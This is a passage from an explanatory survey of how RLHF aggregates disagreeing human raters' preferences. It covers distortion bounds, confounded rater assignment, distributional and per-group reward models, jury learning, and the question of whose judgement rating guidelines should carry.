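They also show that Borda count never exceeds the square of this number, so neither does RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Largest gap, s | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Pooling raters' choices causes very little loss when their preferences are weak compared with the noise in those choices. The possible loss grows as preferences get stronger, for the same reason that strong preferences hid the wishes of the 40% in the earlier example.

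The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make RLHF much worse. The next table adapts a case that Gölz and colleagues constructed, with s = 5.

| Response | Value to 95% of raters | Value to 5% of raters | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 4.2% |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| C | 5 | 0 | 4.75 | – |

Nearly everyone wants C, but suppose the starting model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps it that way, so the language model effectively has to choose between A and B. Raters pick A over B 69% of the time, and on average A is worth almost four times as much. But if nearly all the comparisons in the data are between C and one of the others, the reward model scores B about 0.3 points above A, because B beats C slightly more often than A does. Something like this could happen if a developer mostly had raters compare the model's responses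 with polished text by a human writer.

In such cases the distortion grows exponentially with s. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when raters compare responses generated by the starting model.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, rather than fitting scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that it always achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty.

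All these figures come from cases that the researchers built to be as bad as possible, so they are a poor guide to the loss on ordinary prompts. They are also ratios, so they depend on where the scale's zero is set. If every response in the example with 20% and 80% were worth 5 points more to everybody, A would average 6.0 and the others 5.4. People would still lose 0.6 points, but the ratio would fall to 1.1.

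In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured the loss using scores that 3,369 people had given to four coffees. They used the scores to simulate one error-free comparison per person, and trained systems to decide how often to serve each coffee. They then checked the results against other people's scores, for the whole population and for groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise.

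Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix, raised average satisfaction compared with serving all four coffees equally often, but lowered it in several groups. In the worst-off group, distortion averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for the equal mix and 1.08 for a system that took group membership into account. A similar test used synthetic ratings of six answers to why the sky is blue. There Nash learning did better than the equal mix even for the worst-off group (1.36 against 1.74), partly because the equal mix gave one of two wrong answers a third of the time. Learning from pooled comparisons therefore helped everyone when some options were plainly bad, but benefited some groups at the expense of others when the options were a matter of taste.

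### When different raters see different prompts

A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn different preferences for different kinds of prompt. If different raters judge each kind, those preferences may reflect who did the rating. Suppose raters in a London office choose the shorter of two responses 80% of the time, and raters in a Leeds office choose the longer one 80% of the time, whatever the subject. If the developer assigns prompts to the offices at random, the shorter response is chosen half the time overall and the reward model learns no preference about length.

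Now suppose that London gets all the questions about cooking and Leeds gets all the questions about travel. The reward model learns to score short responses 1.39 points higher on cooking and 1.39 points lower on travel. The difference between the raters appears in the reward model as a difference between prompts, even though nobody in either office thinks cooking calls for shorter answers than travel.

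Developers usually test a reward model on ratings they left out of training, but this test does not expose the mistake if those ratings come from the same arrangement. The reward model will predict 80% of them, compared with 50% under random assignment when length is the only difference. A developer who judged the data by this test would therefore prefer the flawed arrangement.

Such patterns can arise unplanned. When raters choose their own topics, as most did in PRISM and in Anthropic's early project, people with different tastes are likely to write different prompts. Sending medical questions to doctors is sensible, but the reward model will learn the doctors' taste in length and tone along with their medical judgement. A developer can guard against this by giving every rater some prompts from a common pool, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and checking whether their ratings of the same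 items differ.

The same thing can happen when labels are based on different criteria. In Anthropic's data, some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and on ordinary choices about helpfulness.

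| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Predicted the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of label still scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Raters had judged harmlessness in conversations where they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt usually showed which criterion applied. This probably helped the reward model apply the right criterion in plain cases. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, which may be why the reward model so often favoured helpfulness instead.

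These researchers knew which criterion each label was based on. A developer whose raters have settled on different meanings of "good" without saying so could get a similar mixture and have no record of it.

### How training enlarges a small lead

Training a language model on the reward model's scores can turn raters' slight preference for one response into a near-certainty that the language model will produce it. For example, the 60–40 split over how to answer a grieving user became 98–2 with a penalty β of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model. The next table varies both the split and the penalty, again assuming that the starting model produces the two responses equally often.

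| Raters choosing X | X's share with β = 1 | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. A smaller β weakens the penalty, and the model exaggerates the split. As β approaches zero, the model comes to give only the response with the highest Borda count, as Gölz and colleagues note. In the example with X, Y and Z, the model would give Y about 95% of the time at β = 0.1, although most raters prefer X to Y.

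A small lead may also depend on who happened to do the rating. If 1,000 people each judge a pair once and 51% choose X, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a different group of 1,000 could easily have favoured Y. The trained model would then have favoured Y just as strongly.

Keeping only one winner per prompt exaggerates small differences before any training. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, each prompt had three responses, in positions A, B and C. A majority of judges accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. When the researchers kept only the most widely accepted response to each prompt, A won 57 times, B 36 and C 14. Part of A's lead may come from how they broke ties, since B received more acceptances overall (220 against A's 212). An arbitrary tie-breaking rule can therefore decide which of several well-liked responses becomes the target.

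### Keeping or dropping disputed ratings

A developer could try to avoid these effects by training only on pairs that raters agree about. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) tested this on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries. The researchers took pairs that more than one person had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix of agreement levels, and a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

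The reward model trained on data with mixed agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on data with low agreement was clearly the least accurate. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would mean a reward model put the summaries in the same order as the experts.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
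|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High-agreement pairs were best for training a reward model to detect factual inconsistency, and mixed pairs were best for coherence and relevance. The researchers suggest that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a reward model may learn only superficial signs of quality unless its training data also includes some close calls.

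They then used each reward model to train a small summarizer and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with summaries by human writers. Mixed agreement again gave the best result and low agreement the worst. With high agreement, two of the three overlap measures didn't improve during training.

These results are good evidence against discarding every disputed pair, but the advantage of a deliberate mixture over a random sample is less certain. The random sample had a similar spread of agreement and came close on most measures, and word overlap with a human-written summary is a crude test of quality. It is also unclear from the study why raters disagreed. They may have split because two summaries were nearly equal in quality, or because two good summaries suited different tastes.

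Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, went further and studied how disagreement affects the behaviour of the trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Everyone rated items from the same set of 1,761 responses, so that differences between groups of raters would not reflect different topics. About three people rated each response, and they gave different scores in 85% of cases. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

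| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. The figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because the methods also differ in how much data they keep. Only about 15% of responses (some 260 of the 1,761) had unanimous ratings, so the poor result in the last row may reflect a lack of data. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, since each gives at most one label per response, and averaging did considerably better. But with about three raters and five possible scores, some responses may have had no majority, which would also leave majority voting with less data.

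An average also keeps some information about the strength of the ratings. If two people rate a response 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3. Another comparison in the study suggests that strength matters. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. They dropped neutral ratings in the conversion, so here too the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

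The study also found that a model's behavior depends on whose ratings it is trained on. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity, on a scale of 100, than models trained on equal numbers of men's ratings. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White and on Black participants' ratings differed by 4.6 points. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had. Perhaps models changed less when trained on ratings from people who already found most responses good enough.

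A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' responses, and its scores matched human experts' judgements 85% of the time. Its scores for toxicity or emotional awareness may be closer to one group's judgements than another's, so they show that the trained models came to behave differently, but not which group's model was better.

The differences between groups were also small compared with the disagreement within them. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure similar to kappa. A developer who trained one model on women's ratings and another on men's would still be pooling ratings from people who often disagreed about the same response.

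## Reward models that represent raters separately

When raters are divided over two responses, a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons together gives the responses similar or equal scores. Other kinds of reward model preserve more information about the disagreement. Some give each response a range of scores, and others fit a separate reward function to each group or person. Which kind a developer chooses depends largely on whether the data show which rater made each comparison.

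### Why it matters who made each choice

Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B. They may all be indifferent, or half may always prefer A and half always B. To find out, the developer can show every rater the pair again with a few words changed in each response, so that raters are less likely to repeat an answer from memory. Indifferent raters will repeat their first choice half the time, while raters with a fixed preference will always repeat it.

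| Raters | A both times | B both times | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In both rows, A wins half the comparisons on each of the two pairs, so a developer can't distinguish the two situations from one comparison per anonymous rater. Two comparisons per rater don't help either if the developer didn't keep a record of who made them. With that record, ten raters are enough, because ten indifferent people would all repeat their choices only about once in 1,000 trials.

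Real raters will often fall between the two rows. If the members of each camp prefer their favourite by two points and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, they will make the same choice 79% of the time when asked again.

### A range of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, a method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no record of who rated. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and A beats B whenever a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's:

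P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose A's mean is one point above B's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation rises to 2 and B's stays at 0.5, A wins 69% of the time. A second, categorical version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so its distributions can have two peaks.

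An evenly split pair can't be used to estimate the spread of either response's scores (σ), because two responses with equal means are each preferred 50% of the time whatever their spreads. The reward model has to learn a response's spread from comparisons with many others. A divisive response sometimes loses to poor responses and sometimes beats good ones. The same happens to a response that raters judge erratically, so a wide spread may mean either that raters disagree with each other or that individual raters are inconsistent.

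The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the reward model which criterion a label used. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses:

r² = variance of the mean scores/(variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both combined. The drop on the combined labels shows that the method can detect an unrecorded mixture of criteria.

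To make the scoring cautious, they then used the first percentile of each response's distribution instead of the mean, so a wider spread lowers the score. For example, a harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 scores about −5.0, while a safe refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −0.2. The table compares reward models trained on both kinds of label.

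| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Predicted the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version with cautious scoring roughly halved the failures on jailbreaks and lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. The cautious scoring produced this gain, since both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model when scored by their means. Real raters supplied the labels, but the hidden difference was between two criteria, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects differences between people.

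Caution can also work against a minority. Suppose 80% of people value a response at −0.5 and 20% value it at 5. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so a bell curve puts the first percentile at about −4.5, although nobody values the response below −0.5. The bell-curve version would penalize the response because the 20% value it so highly. The categorical version could avoid this if it learned the distribution's true shape.

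A simpler method keeps a single score for each response but trains the reward model to be less decisive about disputed pairs. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, calculate a margin from n judgements of a pair, k of which favour A:

m = |k − n/2|/(n/2)

The margin is 1 if the judgements are unanimous, 0.6 if they split eight to two and 0 if they split evenly. The training penalty for each recorded choice becomes

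penalty = log(1 + exp(m − (r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

When the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, the penalty is 0.69 if the raters were unanimous and 0.31 if they were evenly split. Training therefore pushes the two scores further apart on pairs where raters agree.

This method needs several judgements of each pair, but not the raters' identities. Having people judge existing datasets again would have been too expensive, so Padmakumar and colleagues had a Llama 3 model judge each training pair ten times. For the test, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 other pairs. On the 106 pairs where the prompt had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the rest it stayed at 0.80.

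The gain is small enough to be due to chance. In individual datasets of 25 pairs, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions. The researchers acknowledge that evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate the range of human opinion. The training included no real disagreement, and the test relied on guesses about other people's preferences.

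### Several reward functions

If the data link each rater's choices, a developer can sort raters into groups without knowing anything else about them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and repeat two steps until the groups settle:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together.
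2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the raters assigned to it.

They then train one language model to raise the reward of the worst-off group:

objective = lowest average of r_u(response) over the groups u − β × (distance from the starting model)

At each step, the algorithm calculates the average reward for each group and updates the language model using the reward model of the group with the lowest average.

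In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated raters from descriptions of two groups with different preferences. With 30 raters in each group, the sorting put everyone in the right group after four rounds. A single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's when the groups were equal in size. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

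The next table gives the minority's results for three such pairs of groups. Each figure shows how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, favoured the trained model's response over the starting model's.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Single reward model, groups of ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

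MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where the gain is between two and eight points. The majority did slightly better too. With 50 test prompts, any one of these gains could be chance, but all three favour MaxMin-RLHF. In the other experiment, which also used simulated raters, a sentiment classifier favouring positive film reviews supplied 80% of the choices, and a rule favouring short text supplied the rest. Ordinary RLHF produced long positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones.

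This evidence does not address a weakness in the objective. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but adding two points to every score in one group's model can change which group has the lowest average, and so which group is favored in training. A developer first has to give the models a common unit and a common zero, for example by setting each group's average score for the starting model's responses to zero.

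*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches for a set of reward functions without any record of which rater made each choice. Each function should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other function matches all the same choices plus at least one more. The algorithm starts with random candidates and shuffles the raters' choices. It keeps the candidates that match the first choice, then those among them that match the second, and so on, skipping any choice that no remaining candidate matches. The survivor goes into the next pool. After many rounds, each with a new ordering, the algorithm alters the survivors slightly and repeats the process with them.

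When raters contradict each other, the choice that comes first in the ordering wins, so different orderings favour different groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, if raters never make mistakes, the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal. Without that assumption, the algorithm would probably mistake the indifferent raters in the first table for two opposing groups. A reward function usually scores two near-identical pairs alike, so the algorithm would probably produce one function that favours A and another that favours B.

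Unlike distributional preference learning, which gives each response a separate distribution, the method uses whole reward functions that show whether the same users dislike different responses. For example, if two responses in a conversation each please half the users and annoy the other half, the reward functions show whether the same half is annoyed both times, which matters for fairness over a long interaction. The researchers report better results than existing methods in simulated grid worlds and robot tasks, and in detecting jailbreaks with a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences.

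### Shared factors with personal weights

Groups may still contain people who disagree. Fitting a full reward model to each person would require far more data than most raters supply, so several methods assume that people weigh the same few factors differently. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes rater i's reward function as

r_i(response) = w_i1 × φ_1(response) + w_i2 × φ_2(response) + …

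All raters share the same factors φ, but each rater has their own weights w. In the earlier example, two raters judged three answers to a medical question, one caring only about brevity and the other only about accuracy. No single set of scores fitted their pooled choices, but with brevity and accuracy as the factors, weights of (3, 0) and (0, 3) reproduce both raters' scores exactly.

These low-rank methods require data showing which choices came from the same person, and the factorization paper assumes that several people have judged each prompt. *LoRe* (2025) learns the factors from existing raters, then needs only a few choices from a new person to set that person's weights. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict the weights from facts about the rater, such as age or education. For 20 such facts and a reward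 model with 4,096 internal features, a full table of interactions has 81,920 entries. Restricting it to three factors leaves 12,348. They tested their method in simulations and on a benchmark in which reward models stand in for people.

The most informative test on real raters found no benefit from the personal weights. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) first found a fault in LoRe's published code. It stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the chosen response by its formatting. Correcting this cut accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model used as the starting point. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected their reported figures.

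Eldagla and colleagues then split each rater's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part:

w_i = shared weights + personal deviation of rater i

They fitted this model to 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from the shared part. Restricting the test to people with at least 200 comparisons made no difference, and the personal deviations were no more useful on PRISM, which has about a tenth as much data per person.

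The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. On 60 simulated raters with planted preferences, weights fitted to each rater predicted 91% of that rater's choices, while a single set of weights for everybody predicted 52%. After the researchers planted two opposed groups in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%.

This result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that people want different things from a model. Eldagla and colleagues say it concerns what one method can recover from the features of one 8-billion-parameter reward model, and does not show that people lack individual preferences. People might also disagree strongly on a few topics, such as faith, and weakly on the rest, in which case average accuracy over all topics would hardly change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a record of each rater will improve a reward model by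 itself.

Separating the shared part of the reward model from personal deviations also helps a developer check whether raters apply the guidelines the same way. If the personal deviations improve prediction, the guidelines have not made the raters agree, and the developer can look up whose choices differ and on which prompts. If every rater follows an error in the guidelines, the error ends up in the shared part, and this method cannot distinguish it from what the developer wanted.

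### Adapting to a new person

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* applies this to raters. A network receives one person's choices between several pairs of options and predicts that person's choice on a new pair.

The paper proves that a simple version of such a network can remain wrong about some new people even with unlimited examples. Choices reveal too little about the strength of a preference, especially a strong one. The researchers therefore add response times, using a model from psychology in which people accumulate evidence until they reach a decision:

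gap in score = ½ × (average choice/average response time)

A choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Doubling a preference from 10 points to 20 leaves the average choice almost unchanged but halves the average time, so the formula recovers the difference.

Response times raised a GPT-2 network's accuracy from 69% to 88% on simulated people unlike those in its training data. The real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 examples from people it had not trained on, the network predicted 63% of choices without response times and 71% with them. The paper does not compare these figures with those of a single pooled reward model. Response times may be less useful for text, because a rater who takes a minute may just be reading a long answer.

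Eldagla and colleagues tried a different method of adapting to new people who had judged real responses. They learned the factors and shared weights from 140 people, then fitted personal deviations for 60 others. With five comparisons from each new person, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone. With more comparisons the difference shrank towards zero, but adaptation never improved accuracy.

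### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts each rater's judgement and lets the developer decide which raters' predicted judgements count. The paper applies the model to detecting toxic comments, not to RLHF, but a developer could score a language model's responses in the same way.

The network predicts each rater's rating of a comment from the comment's text and what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups. The developer specifies the characteristics of the jurors, such as gender or politics, for a jury that commonly has 12 seats. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median jury's verdict and the share of juries that would have decided otherwise. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

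The test used ratings of 107,620 comments by 17,280 people, with five ratings per comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the dataset's mix of raters implied, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

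This is a much larger gain from modelling individuals than Eldagla and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of rating. Some people call nearly everything toxic, and Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that adding just one constant per rater greatly improves predictions of scores. That constant cancels out when a rater compares two responses, so learning how strict the rater is does not help to predict which one they will choose.

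### Cost, thin data and privacy

Separate reward models take more compute to train and run than a single shared one. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning updates, and that balancing competing groups can make training unstable. Low-rank methods need less compute because each additional person adds only a few weights to a shared network. Gordon and colleagues trained their jury model on a single graphics card. A developer can first give several raters the same small sample of pairs, to see whether they differ enough to justify the extra compute.

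The objection that each rater provides too little data is strongest for large crowds. InstructGPT's contractors judged some 800 prompts each on average, while most PRISM participants held only six conversations. The usual remedy is to share information between raters. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), for example, gives raters' reward models a common component and learns a smaller individual part for each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that earlier methods treat a person's weights as exact even when they are based on a few choices, and learns a range of plausible weights instead. When a person has provided little data, using the shared weights is a reasonable default, and the evidence from Community Alignment suggests that it does not reduce accuracy.

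Privacy is a harder problem for jury learning than for the other methods, because a developer can only reserve seats for groups whose members have disclosed their gender, race or politics. Grouping raters by their choices, or fitting personal weights, requires only a random code for each person. But the choices linked to a code can still reveal personal information. For example, someone who consistently prefers religious answers is probably religious. A developer can limit the risk by restricting access to the codes and deleting them after training, though a model that adapts to its users has to keep some record of what each one prefers.

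### Choosing one response in the end

A model has to give some response, however many reward functions its developer learns, and Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can please everybody. Suppose the developer has learned the following scores for two groups, on a common scale.

| Response | Group with 80% of people | Group with 20% of people | Average over people | Worst-off group | Jury with equal seats |
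|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 2.0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

Averaging over people selects A, protecting the worst-off group selects B, and a jury with equal seats selects C. The data do not determine which rule is right. A pooled reward model also applies a rule, but the developer cannot see what another rule would have chosen, or change the rule without collecting new data or retraining.

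With separate reward functions, the developer can run all three rules over a sample of real prompts and count how often they select different responses. If the rules nearly always agree, a single reward model is enough for those prompts. Where the rules disagree, somebody has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

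## Whose judgement the shared guidelines should carry

Whoever writes a rating project's guidelines largely decides whose preferences the model will follow, before any rater sees a response. Raters who follow the guidelines well will agree with each other, but only because they are all applying the writer's judgement. If a company's staff decide that a model should sound neutral, trained raters will pick the neutral response even if they or the public would prefer another.

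Coyne argues that whose judgement to use depends on the question, so a developer should first decide what its raters are there to do.

### Three roles for raters

On the view that raters share one reward function, raters extend the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to judge. Coyne describes two other roles. Raters who give *evidence* tell the developer something it does not know, either about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community, such as whether people there find a word offensive. Raters who exercise *authority* settle the question, and the developer follows their decision even if it thinks they are wrong. In a court, a clerk who drafts an opinion for a judge extends the judge's judgement, an expert witness gives evidence, and a jury has authority.

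A developer with better information can reasonably set aside evidence, but not a decision it has agreed to accept. Similarly, the losing side in an election accepts the result without coming to agree with it.

Being hired to compare responses does not by itself give raters authority over a company or its users. Coyne argues that they have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, so that as a group they can represent it, and the developer consents to the arrangement. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". One objection is that raters answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that a developer could do the same once it has set up the process.

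Each role calls for a different kind of rating project.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Which response best fits company policy? | Gold labels, agreement between raters | A single majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this response true? | Agreement between raters | A single majority label is usually enough |
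| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of raters giving each answer |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Should the model be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A rule that people can defend as fair, often starting from majority vote |

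Suppose ten raters judge whether a response is harmful and four say yes. If the raters are extending the developer's judgement, the developer can record a "no" and treat the four as mistaken. If their answers are evidence of what a community thinks, recording only "no" omits the fact that 40% of them consider the response harmful. If the raters have authority over the decision, six votes to four may be enough to allow the response, but a rule requiring two-thirds approval would block it.

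### Combinations that defeat themselves

A developer cannot give raters authority if it also selects them for agreeing with its own views. Suppose 60 people in a representative sample of 100 want the model to answer a certain political question and 40 want it to decline. The developer's gold labels treat answering as correct, and the developer drops half of the 40 for failing to match them. Of the 80 people left, 75% support the developer's policy. The developer could then announce that three quarters of a public panel agreed with it, although only 60% of the original sample did.

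Coyne calls this kind of mismatch between a project and its public description "misattribution". He considers it especially serious because the raters may seem responsible for harm when the developer has kept most of the control.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since raters cannot aim at both the company's opinion and an independent standard when the two differ. In Anthropic's early project on helpful and harmless assistants, researchers let raters interpret both words for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel. Coyne thinks this made the raters' judgement less independent, though he accepts that it may have been necessary in practice. The conflict disappears if the developer wants to follow the independent standard. A company whose policy is to respect local ideas of offensiveness should choose raters who know those ideas, whether or not they resemble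 its staff.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's argument that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were picked at random.

Vague instructions can mix the roles unintentionally. InstructGPT's raters were told that their job was to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could take this to mean applying company policy, a personal opinion or the standards of a community, and different raters could read it differently. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. This is plausible, since raters disagreed as much when given a one-sentence definition of hate speech as when asked for their personal feelings, but he doesn't test it directly. A developer could do so cheaply by randomly assigning raters to the different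 questions in the table above and having them all judge the same responses.

### Four test cases

Coyne's proposal to split the rating task works well in some of his own examples but leaves the hard part undone in others.

There is no correct answer to whether a model should sound excited or neutral. Coyne leaves this decision to the developer, because the model is the developer's product and other people have no standing to demand a particular tone. Raters who know what customers like can offer that knowledge as evidence, but the developer still makes the choice.

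He treats medical dosage as a question of fact, on which the developer's staff and most raters have no advantage over each other. The choice of raters therefore matters more than their number. If raters make mistakes independently, a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time when each rater is right 70% of the time, but only 25% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. For dosage questions, a developer would do better with three pharmacists than with a representative sample of the public.

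Coyne considers whether a model may reproduce offensive words from popular music. He sees no fact about offensiveness beyond what the community thinks, so raters should be evidence of its standards. But a representative sample of 100 might include only five people from the group that a word insults, and if only those five object, the recorded rate of objection is 5%. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which includes a wide range of people so that the developer hears about harms that outsiders would miss. A developer has to decide whether it wants to know how many people object or who would be hurt, and it may need a different pool for each.

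Political controversy is the hardest of the four. Coyne asks whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the election had a winner, he assigns the choice to raters with authority, because refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy. Evidence settles who won, and no vote should change that answer. A representative body could decide whether the model should discuss the result, but if it voted for refusal, it would be keeping a well-established fact from users. Coyne allows that such a body's discretion could be limited, but he does not say who would set the limits.

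Splitting the task also leaves open how to weigh the parts when they conflict, as when raters judge a response accurate but offensive. Coyne points out that any method with a single reward has to weigh them somehow, and says developers can also ask whether this decision calls for extension, evidence or authority. That is a fair reply, but in practice the developer still decides which role governs which question, so it keeps considerable power even over matters it hands to the public.

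### The developer's claim and the public's

Developers have an interest in how their products behave. Coyne mentions their reputation and perhaps their freedom of speech, since users may take a model's words as the company's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. Coyne also sees value in keeping responsibility in one place. If an outside panel sets the rules and a user gets hurt, the company can blame the panel, and the panel can say it only answered the questions it was given.

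On the other side, Coyne warns that leaving decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. People have more reason to accept decisions with large effects when a broader, more representative group makes them. This argument is strongest where a model's behaviour affects people who never chose to use it. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's tone can change the settings or use another product, but a voter cannot escape the effects of political messages that other people generate with a chatbot.

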